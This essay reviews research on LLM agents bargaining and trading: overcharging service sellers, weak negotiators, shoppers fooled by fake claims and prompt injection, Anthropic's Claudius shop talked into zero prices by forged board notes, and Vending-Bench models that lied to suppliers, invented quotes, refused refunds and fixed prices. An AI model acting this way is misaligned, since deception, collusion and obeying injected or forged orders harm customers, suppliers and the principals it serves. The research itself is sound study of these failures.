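Complaints are of little use when buyers can't tell they were cheated. A driver whose car works after a repair may never know whether a cheaper repair would have been enough. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such services with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1.

Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the seller could tell which. Solving it was worth $10 to the buyer. A major treatment cost the seller $6 and fixed either problem, while a minor one cost $2 and fixed only the small one. The sellers set a price for each treatment. With no rules, they could provide the minor treatment whatever the problem was and charge for the major one. Sellers told to maximize their own payoff always planned to do this, as did sellers with no stated objective.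 Sellers told to care only about fairness mostly treated buyers honestly.

When the agents met only once, buyers avoided the fair sellers as well as the dishonest ones, so neither earned anything. When sellers were liable for solving the problem, every buyer entered the market, but sellers could still overcharge. At the average prices they posted, a selfish seller would earn about $4 per customer under this rule, and a fair one about $3.

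Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets, varying whether buyers could recognize sellers they had used before and whether sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually provided. The table shows average profits per agent per round.

| Rules | Selfish sellers | Fair sellers | Buyers from selfish sellers | Buyers from fair sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.31 | −$0.01 | $2.50 | $5.55 |
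| Recognizable sellers | $1.57 | $0.93 | $0.87 | $4.42 |
| Accurate billing | $0.54 | $0.85 | $1.93 | $4.04 |
| Both | $0.85 | $1.15 | $2.29 | $4.10 |

Fair sellers earned more than selfish ones only when bills had to match the treatment. Under this rule, they also earned more than sellers with no stated objective. Selfish sellers still gave the minor treatment to buyers with big problems at least 97% of the time, but they could not charge the higher price for it, and competition pushed their average price down to about $2.70. Fair sellers charged about $5.80 and still attracted nearly all the buyers.

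Being able to recognize sellers did not reliably protect buyers. Each buyer knew only its own history with a seller, and many kept returning to sellers that had cheated them as long as prices were low. When sellers were selfish and no other rules applied, buyers did worse if they could recognize sellers than if they couldn't.

Fair sellers' higher profits also depended on the absence of dishonest competitors, since all sellers in a given market had the same objective. Buyers chose mainly on price and paid little attention to whether a seller had a reason to cheat, so in a mixed market many would probably choose a dishonest seller charging $2.70 over a fair one charging $5.80.

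## What happens to weaker and more trusting agents

An agent can lose money by being too trusting, as when a buyer picks the cheapest seller without asking whether it has a reason to cheat. It can also lose money by bargaining badly or by giving away more than it needs to. These weaknesses are easy to confuse because they all lead to a worse deal.

Suppose an agent sells its owner's lamp for $65 when the owner would have accepted $60 and the buyer would have paid $100. The agent may be less capable than the buyer's agent and have missed how quickly the bids were rising. It may be too trusting and have believed a false claim that a nearby shop had the same lamp for $66. Or it may be too generous and have left the buyer most of the gain even though it understood its position and doubted the claim. A more capable model might fix the first problem. An overly trusting agent needs a way to check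 claims, and an overly generous one may only need firmer instructions.

Of these weaknesses, generosity is the most closely related to scruples. An honest, considerate agent can be as good at arithmetic and as hard to fool as a ruthless one, so the losses of weak models are poor evidence that kindness costs money. In real cases, though, it can be hard to tell which weakness caused a loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a shop agent that journalists talked into giving away its entire stock. The agent may have been credulous, generous or both.

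Experiments that pair a strong model with a weak one mainly test capability. Magentic Marketplace tests how credulous agents are and how well they search. Few experiments isolate generosity from other traits.

### What a weaker model costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over consumer goods with a listed retail price. The seller had a wholesale cost to cover, and the buyer had one of five budgets. The lowest budget was below the wholesale cost, so the right outcome in that case was no deal.

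To measure the effect of a capability gap, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the strong agent. The weak agents were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. The table shows how prices changed when a weak model replaced DeepSeek-R1 as buyer or seller while DeepSeek-R1 kept the other role. It covers the 39 sales that every pairing completed.

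| Weak model | As a buyer, it paid | As a seller, it received |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% more | 14.1% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% more | 7.6% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% more | 6.9% less |

These are changes in price, and the percentage effect on a seller's profit is larger. Suppose an item costs the seller $75 and a strong agent sells it for $94. A price 14.1% lower is about $81, which cuts the profit from $19 to about $6.

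The percentages also give most weight to expensive goods, because they compare average payments, which exceeded $1.4 million in most pairings. When every item counts equally, Zhu and colleagues' average discounts imply that weak buyers paid 1% to 3% more and weak sellers received about 5.5% to 12% less.

The choice of seller also mattered more than the choice of buyer in other pairings. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying. A likely reason is that haggling starts from the listed price and the seller decides how much to take off.

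Zhu and colleagues also tested six Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Larger models won bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, against one another and against DeepSeek-R1. This is better evidence that ability matters than a comparison of models from different companies, because models in the same family have more in common.

Even so, the weak models may have lost partly because they were eager to agree. As sellers, GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models closed more deals than average at low profit margins, and an overly generous agent would do the same. The experiment doesn't show whether these models lacked the skill to hold out for a better price or didn't try.

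### Overspending and selling at a loss

Some agents also broke their principals' limits. The table shows how often, averaged over all budget levels.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, so people with little money bore all the risk of overspending. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer with $500 to spend on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, whose agent negotiated a discount and agreed to pay $900. Sellers were also most likely to sell at a loss when the buyer's budget was lowest, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in almost 18.5% of those cases.

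Many buyers with large budgets made a different mistake by telling sellers how much they could spend, although their instructions said not to unless strictly necessary. Sellers often asked for this figure early on and aimed for it once they knew it, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this. Buyers could have declined to state their budgets without lying.

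A large budget also made agents bargain less. Many accepted the seller's price as soon as it fell within their limit, and the average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. A person might therefore do better by giving an agent a limit below their true one, though they risk missing some worthwhile deals.

### Contracts that are worse than no deal

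The models that Zhu and colleagues tested are now old. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* looks for similar errors in nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, some of them newer, and compares their bargaining with a theoretical ideal.

In this experiment, a retailer buys stock from a supplier. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make, and the retailer resells it for $60. The retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. The retailer and supplier alternate offers for up to ten rounds, and each offer names a quantity and a total payment. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

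In the ideal case, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side makes the best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other side's offers. For example, a supplier might infer from a small order that demand is probably low. Agents bargaining this way would settle in 1.25 rounds on average. When each model played itself, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average but still reached agreement 98.9% of the time and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus.

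The agents had instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. The table shows how often at least one side accepted such a contract anyway.

| Tier | Models | Surplus realized | Loss-making contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 19.2% |

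Most of the errors came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two models in the test that don't reason before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does reason first, had an error rate of 2.9%. The two worst models were also among the oldest, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

Most of the errors were bad arithmetic, and 79% came from retailers that overestimated their revenue. For example, suppose a retailer facing low demand considers paying $2,500 for 50 units. Selling all 50 at $60 each would bring in $3,000, for an apparent profit of $500. But demand averages only 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. If demand is normally distributed, the retailer can expect to sell about 39 units for about $2,350, and so lose about $150. Suppliers erred less often, since they only had to check that the payment covered $30 per unit.

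Ordinary software could catch these mistakes by calculating the expected profit before an agent accepts a deal. This check would also distinguish errors from generosity, because an agent could no longer accidentally give away more than its whole gain.

### How the weaker side fares between capable models

Once models are good enough to avoid losses, a difference in capability mainly affects how they split the surplus. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* paired GPT-5.2, as both buyer and seller, with the smaller GPT-5-mini, and every negotiation ended in a deal. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus.

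| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Against a GPT-5.2 opponent, using the weaker model lowered a buyer's result by 2.7 percentage points and a seller's by 14.4. As in the consumer market, weak sellers lost more to a strong opponent than weak buyers did. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly by holding out longer. When it sold to GPT-5-mini, reaching a deal took 0.43 more rounds than when the roles were reversed, and the seller earned $931 per deal instead of $680.

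Time pressure hurt agents more than running on a weaker model did. Both agents knew how much value each side lost with every extra round. In some negotiations, the buyer lost 60% per round and the seller 10%, and in others the reverse. Across the pairings of the two GPT models, switching which side lost more moved the buyer's share between about 26% and 67%.

Yet agents in a weak position did much better than theory predicts. When each model played itself, buyers that lost value faster than the seller received 40.2% of the surplus, compared with 13% in equilibrium. Buyers that lost value more slowly than the seller received 70.9%, compared with 91%. In both cases, the stronger side took less than a perfectly rational agent would have.

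### Which model comes out ahead

In December 2026, Yale University publicized an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). This is almost certainly the experiment by Bergemann and colleagues, which had the same number of negotiations and models and a Yale economist as first author. In that experiment, o3 came out ahead by opening high and then conceding quickly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fastest buyer to concede, came last.

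Poor strategy is at least as likely as concern for the seller to explain Gemini's quick concessions, since all the agents had the same instructions, including advice to concede in shrinking steps.

Which model wins also depends on the setting. In the consumer market that Zhu and colleagues studied, o3 closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. Zhu and colleagues deliberately avoided tuning their prompts, whereas Bergemann and colleagues gave agents bargaining advice and a separate format for binding offers. A model that concedes at the right time under one set of rules may not do so under another.

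*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) compared 18 models that each ran a simulated online business and haggled with suppliers that followed one of six bargaining styles. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81.1% of the available bargaining range, and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, kept 59.6%. Results varied about four times as much between models as between supplier styles. As in Anthropic's comparison of Opus with Haiku, whoever has the weaker model can expect worse prices.

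Nearly all of these negotiations ended in a deal, so the difference between the models was in the prices they got. But the benchmark's suppliers followed fixed styles, and an agent's disadvantage could be larger against a counterpart that adapts to its mistakes.

### Accepting the first offer

Magentic Marketplace, which Microsoft researchers released in October 2025, includes a risk that two-party experiments leave out, which is that an agent may approach a seller it should have avoided and be cheated. In the larger version, 100 assistant agents shopped on behalf of customers among 300 service agents representing businesses. The researchers built one market for Mexican restaurants and another for building contractors.

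Each customer wanted up to three items, plus one or two extra features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, messaged them, received order proposals and paid for one. An order from a business that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other order was worth nothing. For a meal with an average price of $20, an agent that found the right restaurant at $18 gained $22 for its customer. If the customer wanted outdoor seating and the restaurant had none, the customer lost the $18.

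Agents rarely compared proposals. They chose the first one they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time. The researchers conclude that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though the advantage was smaller in some tests. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, for example, it was 4.5-fold (60% versus 13.3%).

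Accepting the first proposal does no harm if the later ones are no better, but it risks giving the order to an unsuitable business that replied quickly. This may be one reason why customers did worse when their agents had more choice. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains in the restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that contacting more unsuitable businesses makes a bad first proposal more likely.

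This habit can also hurt honest sellers. A service agent that asks about a customer's needs before proposing an order could lose the sale to one that replies immediately.

### Believing false claims

To test directly how trusting the agents were, the Microsoft researchers gave some businesses misleading descriptions, including invented credentials, fake evidence of popularity and alarming claims about competitors. Other descriptions used prompt injection, in a milder and a more forceful form.

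Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the more forceful prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business that used prompt injection. The two small models were also especially susceptible to invented credentials and claims of popularity.

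Stronger models were generally harder to fool, but ability didn't fully determine how easily a model was fooled. In the restaurant market, GPT-OSS-20B served its customers better than GPT-4o when descriptions were honest, yet it was among the easiest to deceive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the hardest to deceive but still tended to accept the first proposal, so testing for one weakness can miss another.

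Being too trusting hurts an agent less when its own offers protect it. In the Edinburgh bluffing experiments, uninformed agents were slightly trusting but got the better price because they had started with extreme offers. A customer choosing a restaurant from its description has no such protection, because haggling can't add outdoor seating that the restaurant falsely claimed to have.

Many of the models in Magentic Marketplace are now more than a year old, but more recent tests suggest the problem persists. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test that sent nine models on a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. On 37% of the trips, the model accepted a deal that was clearly fake. Only Claude Opus always avoided it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight accepted the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. The task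 differed from the one in Magentic Marketplace, so comparing the two results can't show how much any company's models have improved.

### Whether counterparts exploit kindness

A generous agent can earn less without anyone exploiting it. If it offers every buyer a $5 discount, it earns $5 less per sale whether or not its buyers are greedy. Exploitation occurs when a counterpart notices the generosity and demands more because of it. Testing for this requires holding ability constant and varying the counterpart.

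Qwen3-Max may be a capable model that others exploited. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, it realized about as much total surplus as the other flagship models when each negotiated against itself. But as a seller, it kept only 33.6% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 21.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. The study calls this "seller-side softness".

Qwen3-Max's results as a buyer don't fit that explanation. It took 61.2% of the surplus when buying from Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2 took only 43.0%. A generally kind agent would presumably have conceded in both roles. When Qwen3-Max sold to the other two models, the total surplus was also lower, at 91.9% and 94.0% of the maximum, compared with more than 98% when they sold to it. Conceding on price transfers surplus to the other side without reducing the total, so Qwen3-Max was probably also agreeing to badly chosen quantities.

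Every agent in the MIT competition ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned more per negotiation, so the benefit of closing more deals outweighed any loss from exploitation. Warm agents usually got less from each completed deal, but they may simply have asked for less.

Project Swap came closer to isolating the effect of agents' instructions, because Anthropic re-ran the same trading floors with different ones. By Colliander's account, the cooperative agents did only slightly worse than ruthless agents of equal ability. Some cooperative agents knowingly settled for less popular books, so they may have accepted their losses by choice rather than under pressure from ruthless agents.

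Tough sellers can also lose business to more generous ones. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the suppliers that conceded least made up 48 of the 424 honest suppliers but received only 4.8% of the money agents spent with honest suppliers. On average, each took in about 40% as much as an easier supplier. They probably earned more on each item, so their lower sales don't show that they made less profit.

A clean test would use the same model for every agent and tell a random subset to care about their counterpart's gain. Software would block loss-making deals, and agents could make only claims that the other side could check. These controls would limit the effects of weak arithmetic and credulity. Both kinds of agent would face ordinary counterparts and opportunistic ones told to look for signs of softness and press harder when they found them. The table shows a possible result with invented figures,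 counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Average earnings per negotiation | Ordinary counterpart | Opportunistic counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral agent | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| Kind agent | $4.80 | $3.30 |
| Cost of kindness | $0.20 | $1.20 |

Here, the kind agent earns 20 cents less than the neutral agent even when nobody tries to take advantage of it. Opportunistic counterparts widen that gap by $1.00, and this increase measures exploitation. The full drop in the kind agent's earnings would overstate exploitation, because the neutral agent also loses 50 cents to opportunistic counterparts.

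Researchers could also pair every counterpart with a kind agent but tell only half of them that it is kind. If the informed counterparts made tougher opening offers than the others, before the agent had said anything, they would be exploiting its reputation rather than how it bargains.

Researchers could get a rough first estimate from the MIT competition's existing data by checking whether warm agents did relatively worse against dominant opponents than against mild ones. Every agent met every other one, so each warm agent faced both types of opponent with the same prompt. Differences in the prompt authors' skill would still complicate the comparison.

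## Agents bargaining with people

Most counterparts in the experiments so far were other language models. People get tired and take offense, and many enjoy looking for a machine's weak points. Some who would never cheat a shopkeeper may be willing to cheat a shop run by software. An agent could therefore earn more or less with the same style against people than against other agents.

### How people treat an AI counterpart

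Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. The first player makes an offer. If the second player rejects it, they make a counteroffer, and if the first player rejects that, the first player makes a final offer. Each additional round multiplies the first player's payoff by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

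If both players cared only about money, they could work out the best opening offer by starting from the end:

- In the final stage, the first player could claim all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 after two delays.
- In the second stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points to match that, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. The remaining 40 points would be worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to the second player.
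- In the first stage, the first player can therefore offer 16 points and keep 84.

In earlier experiments, people bargaining with each other did not follow this prediction closely, and the offers they rejected suggested that they cared about fairness. Fu and colleagues found that people cared less about fairness when bargaining with a machine, offering the agent less than they offered another person.

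In a third condition, the agent's earnings could affect another participant's payment. People did not offer the agent significantly more, but they became more willing to accept unfair offers from it. An agent that presses for a large share may therefore earn more when the other person knows that a human will get the money.

Other experiments that Fu and colleagues review had mixed results. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person. Shen and Jin (2024) found that in hypothetical purchases, people adjusted their counteroffers less when they faced an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. An agent that asks for too much would lose from the first reaction but might gain from the second.

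A GPT-based agent may also bargain differently from a person, which makes it hard to tell whether people are reacting to the fact that it is an AI or to how it bargains. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) avoided this problem by having people play every role. The analysis covers 2,234 people in groups of three. Each player's screen labeled the other two as human or AI, and nobody saw their own label. In each of ten rounds, the players had to agree on how to divide 12 points, and any two could make a deal that left the third with nothing.

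The table shows results for groups that contained both labels. The opening offers are those human-labeled players made when they faced one opponent of each kind.

| | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Points received in opening offers | 3.33 | 2.39 |
| Included in the final agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Earnings per round when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Earnings per round overall | £0.879 | £0.725 |

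AI-labeled players earned about 18% less. Exclusion from deals accounted for 29% of the gap, and worse terms within deals for the other 71%. Even when all three players agreed to a split, AI-labeled players received about 12 pence less. The gap did not clearly change over the ten rounds, although the groups stayed together throughout.

Some groups read that the AI players acted independently, and others read that the AI players acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.160 in the first case and £0.148 in the second. As in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, people were not clearly more generous when a human would benefit, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

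The labels were assigned without regard to how anyone played, so the gap reflects how others saw the labeled players. A scrupulous agent that tells its counterpart it is an AI may therefore earn less than one that passes for a person, even if both make identical offers. Players may have made the low offers because they expected an AI to accept less, rather than out of contempt.

### Whether warmth pays against people

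Warm agents earned more in the MIT competition, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested them only against other agents and left negotiations with people to future research. Their evidence about people is the 0.58 correlation between human and model ratings of satisfaction, based on 228 ratings from a separate study that included human–human and human–AI negotiations.

Vaccaro and colleagues take that correlation as a sign that their findings extend to negotiations involving people, but it is weak evidence for a claim about earnings. With a correlation of 0.58, one set of ratings accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. In the competition, agents' satisfaction also depended almost entirely on whether they reached a deal. If people dislike leaving without a deal too, their ratings would correlate with a model's even if warmth had no effect on people.

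Research on people bargaining with other people is mixed. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an experiment by Jeong and colleagues in which communicating warmly was counterproductive when people haggled over a fixed gain. It also cites a study by Kopelman and colleagues in which displays of positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions. In a third study, anger also won concessions, but only from counterparts with poor alternatives.

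These findings might not apply when the warm or angry negotiator is a machine. A person may discount an agent's friendliness as programming, or find its anger absurd. According to Vaccaro and Curhan, the evidence is mixed on whether people react to an agent's warmth and dominance as they would to a person's. But speaking of tactics in general, Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that what works against an AI agent differs from what works against a person.

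An agent's stamina could be a separate advantage. Vaccaro and Curhan argue that people's behavior shifts with tiredness, emotion and how the other side acts, whereas an agent can stay warm when insulted and firm when someone pleads. A tired person might accept a poor price just to end the conversation, so a patient agent could gain without being rude or dishonest. But the person might instead leave without a deal, and contests between agents provide little evidence about which is more likely, because neither side tires.

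### People, language models and Bayesian agents under the same rules

People and language models also make different offers. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compares 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents, which are programs written specifically for the game. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each set of values the other players might have, and updates these probabilities whenever someone accepts or rejects a trade. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected profit, given its gain and the chance of acceptance.

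Three players each start with ten chips of every color. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has a private value, between 10 cents and $1 per chip, for each of the other colors. The players take turns proposing trades, with three proposals each, and can't talk. If both of the others accept a proposal, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade.

| Players | Share of the maximum total gain | Typical proposals |
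|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Ask for more chips than they give, often rejected |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% | People: about as many chips each way. GPT-4o: often gives more than it asks for, usually accepted |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | Often gives more than it asks for |

The ranges cover versions of the game with two, three and four colors. In the three-color version, GPT-4o reached 62% and people 59%, about the same result with different styles. The language models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have lost them money. Prompting them to consider several proposals before choosing one did not help much.

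The Bayesian agents did well with aggressive offers, but each game had three players of the same kind, and the percentages measure their combined gain. People never played against Bayesian agents or language models, so the results don't show how much an aggressive agent could take from a person.

For example, suppose a green chip is worth 50 cents to both Ann and Bob, while a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ann and 90 cents to Bob. If Bob offers one green chip for one blue chip, Ann gains 30 cents and Bob gains 40. If he offers one green chip for two blue ones, Ann gains only 10 cents and Bob gains $1.30. The second trade is more lopsided, but it doubles the total gain from 70 cents to $1.40 because it moves twice as many blue chips to Bob, who values them more.

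A Bayesian agent in Ann's position would accept, because it takes any trade that leaves it better off, but a person might well refuse to give up two chips for one. People playing this game mostly proposed even exchanges, and many wrote afterwards that they had tried to be fair. The same aggressive offers could therefore earn much less from people than from other Bayesian agents.

When people described their strategies in a survey after the game, 112 responses mentioned maximizing profit and 56 mentioned collaboration. Neither approach was correlated with how well the players did.

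The researchers warn that people who learn they are dealing with a generous model may rationally make more aggressive demands. Both models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less, but people dealing with an accommodating agent have behaved much as the researchers feared.

### Shops that gave away their stock

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to get it to misbehave.

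Employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes. It then let many other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, because it quoted prices without doing research.

Claudius did not learn reliably from its mistakes. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of its customers were staff, it agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, which fits poorly with Vaccaro and Curhan's expectation that agents will maintain an assigned style better than people do.

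Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant customers' requests. That would explain the discounts, but not all of its losses. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though accepting would have both satisfied the customer and made a profit.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got better research tools, a customer-tracking system and a record of what it had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks became rare.

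Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash that set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways fell by half. However, the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item rather than part of it. It rejected more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

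Anthropic gives more credit to a simple procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before replying to the customer who requested it. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Claudius could stop losing money in this way just by knowing its costs before it agreed to a price, without lying to customers or pressuring them.

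The effect of each change is hard to isolate because Anthropic altered the model, tools and instructions over the same period. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so it may have seemed firmer partly because they pushed less.

Claudius also remained easy to mislead. During a vote on a name for the new manager, it believed, without evidence, one employee's claim that their whole part of the organization had voted for "Big Dawg". After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had become the actual CEO, and the people running the project had to intervene.

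Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists test the setups from both phases. According to PYMNTS, nearly 70 of them joined a Slack channel with Claudius and twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, first by convincing it to embrace its "communist roots" and later by showing it forged notes from a board meeting that suspended its AI supervisor's authority. Claudius also approved buying a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which it gave away, and it ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

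The two price cuts show different weaknesses. In the first, Claudius gave in to an argument no shopkeeper should accept, and a firm rule against selling below cost would have stopped it. In the second, it believed a false document. Telling it to bargain harder would not have helped, because an agent that follows its board's orders still has to know which orders are real. A separate program could have verified who was allowed to change the supervisor's authority.

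Employees and journalists who try to break an agent are more persistent than ordinary shoppers, so these losses are probably larger than a typical shop's. But a shop open to the public would attract some people like them, and one customer can share a discount code with many others.

### Honest and deceptive agents with human counterparts

The most direct test would randomly assign people to bargain with an honest or a deceptive agent, or with a soft or a hard one, and measure what each side earned and whether the people would deal with the agent again. Few such experiments exist. Fu et al. and Godazgar et al. varied what people believed about their counterpart, and the shop trials had no comparison group.

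The closest evidence on earnings comes from the market with human buyers in which truth warrants eliminated cheating sellers' advantage. But those sellers were simple programs that did not bargain or talk.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports roughly the kind of experiment needed here, with newer agents. In it, 290 people took part in hiring negotiations with AI agents and in transactions where an agent might conceal information. The study also included 2,000 simulated interactions. It compares the effects of the agents' design with those of people's personalities.

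In another experiment that Fu and colleagues review, Chen and Huang (2026) had people acting as retailers negotiate prices and quantities with language-model suppliers. The results were mostly similar to those of negotiations between two people. But the suppliers won higher prices when retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and both sides could exchange only structured offers. The rules of a negotiation can therefore cause a person to lose money to an agent even when the agent doesn't lie or insult them.

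It is also unclear whether people would return to an agent that out-bargained them. Participants in Project Deal barely noticed when a weaker model had represented them. If people do notice a bad deal, though, bargaining hard could cost an agent money later. Vaccaro and Curhan cite research on human negotiators in which satisfaction with one negotiation predicted better financial results in the next.

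In deals between language models, *PieArena* found that agents with better reputation scores than their opponents took smaller shares of the surplus, by about 1.8 percentage points for a typical difference in scores. That is almost the same size as the advantage associated with lying more. An agent that maximizes its share of each deal may therefore damage its reputation, which would matter if its counterparts could choose whether to deal with it again.

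In an older experiment summarized by the British Psychological Society, people became more willing to deceive after briefly negotiating with a tough bot, even though the bot had not deceived them. If language-model agents have the same effect, an honest agent could lose money to a person who learned to expect hard bargaining from someone else's agent.

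## Year-long business competitions between models

Most negotiation experiments end too soon to show whether hard bargaining costs an agent money later. Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year, so an agent can deal with the same suppliers and rivals repeatedly. Andon Labs, which built the benchmark, has published the models' earnings and excerpts from their emails and private reasoning, so we can compare how each model behaved with how much it earned.

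### How the simulated year works

Andon Labs gives each agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco that costs $2 a day. An agent that can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. Agents find wholesalers online and order from them by email. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and even the honest ones try to get the highest price they can. Reliable suppliers sometimes close, and deliveries are sometimes late.

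Under the instructions, the agent will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Each refund lowers that balance, and honesty improves the agent's score only if it brings in money. Commentators on the spring results also quoted an instruction to "do whatever it takes" to maximize the balance, so it is hard to tell whether a model acted ruthlessly by inclination or because it was following instructions.

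In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, the agents can email one another, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. Сизов (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that the agents in July's games knew their rivals were models but saw only human names. They could also report one another to "management", which sent the same automated reply every time and never intervened.

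### Conduct and earnings in 2026

The table compares the main models that Andon Labs tested in 2026. Solo balances are averages of five or six runs.

| Model | Conduct | Solo balance | Arena result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Lied to suppliers and about refunds, organized a cartel | $8,018 | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds | $10,937 | Behind GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Quoted real prices, refunded every customer, joined some cartels | $7,524 | Ahead of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |
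| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fixed prices less often, no other deception found | Well below Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Lied to suppliers, started cartels | Well below Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid refunds, broke two truces | $9,619 | About $7,400 (first) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes, paid almost no refunds, broke 11 truces | $11,182 | About $7,000 (second) |
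| GPT-6 Astra | Never lied | $15,515 | — |
| GPT-6 Sol | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for | $14,428 | $10,530 (first) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion | $9,235 | $8,094 (second) |
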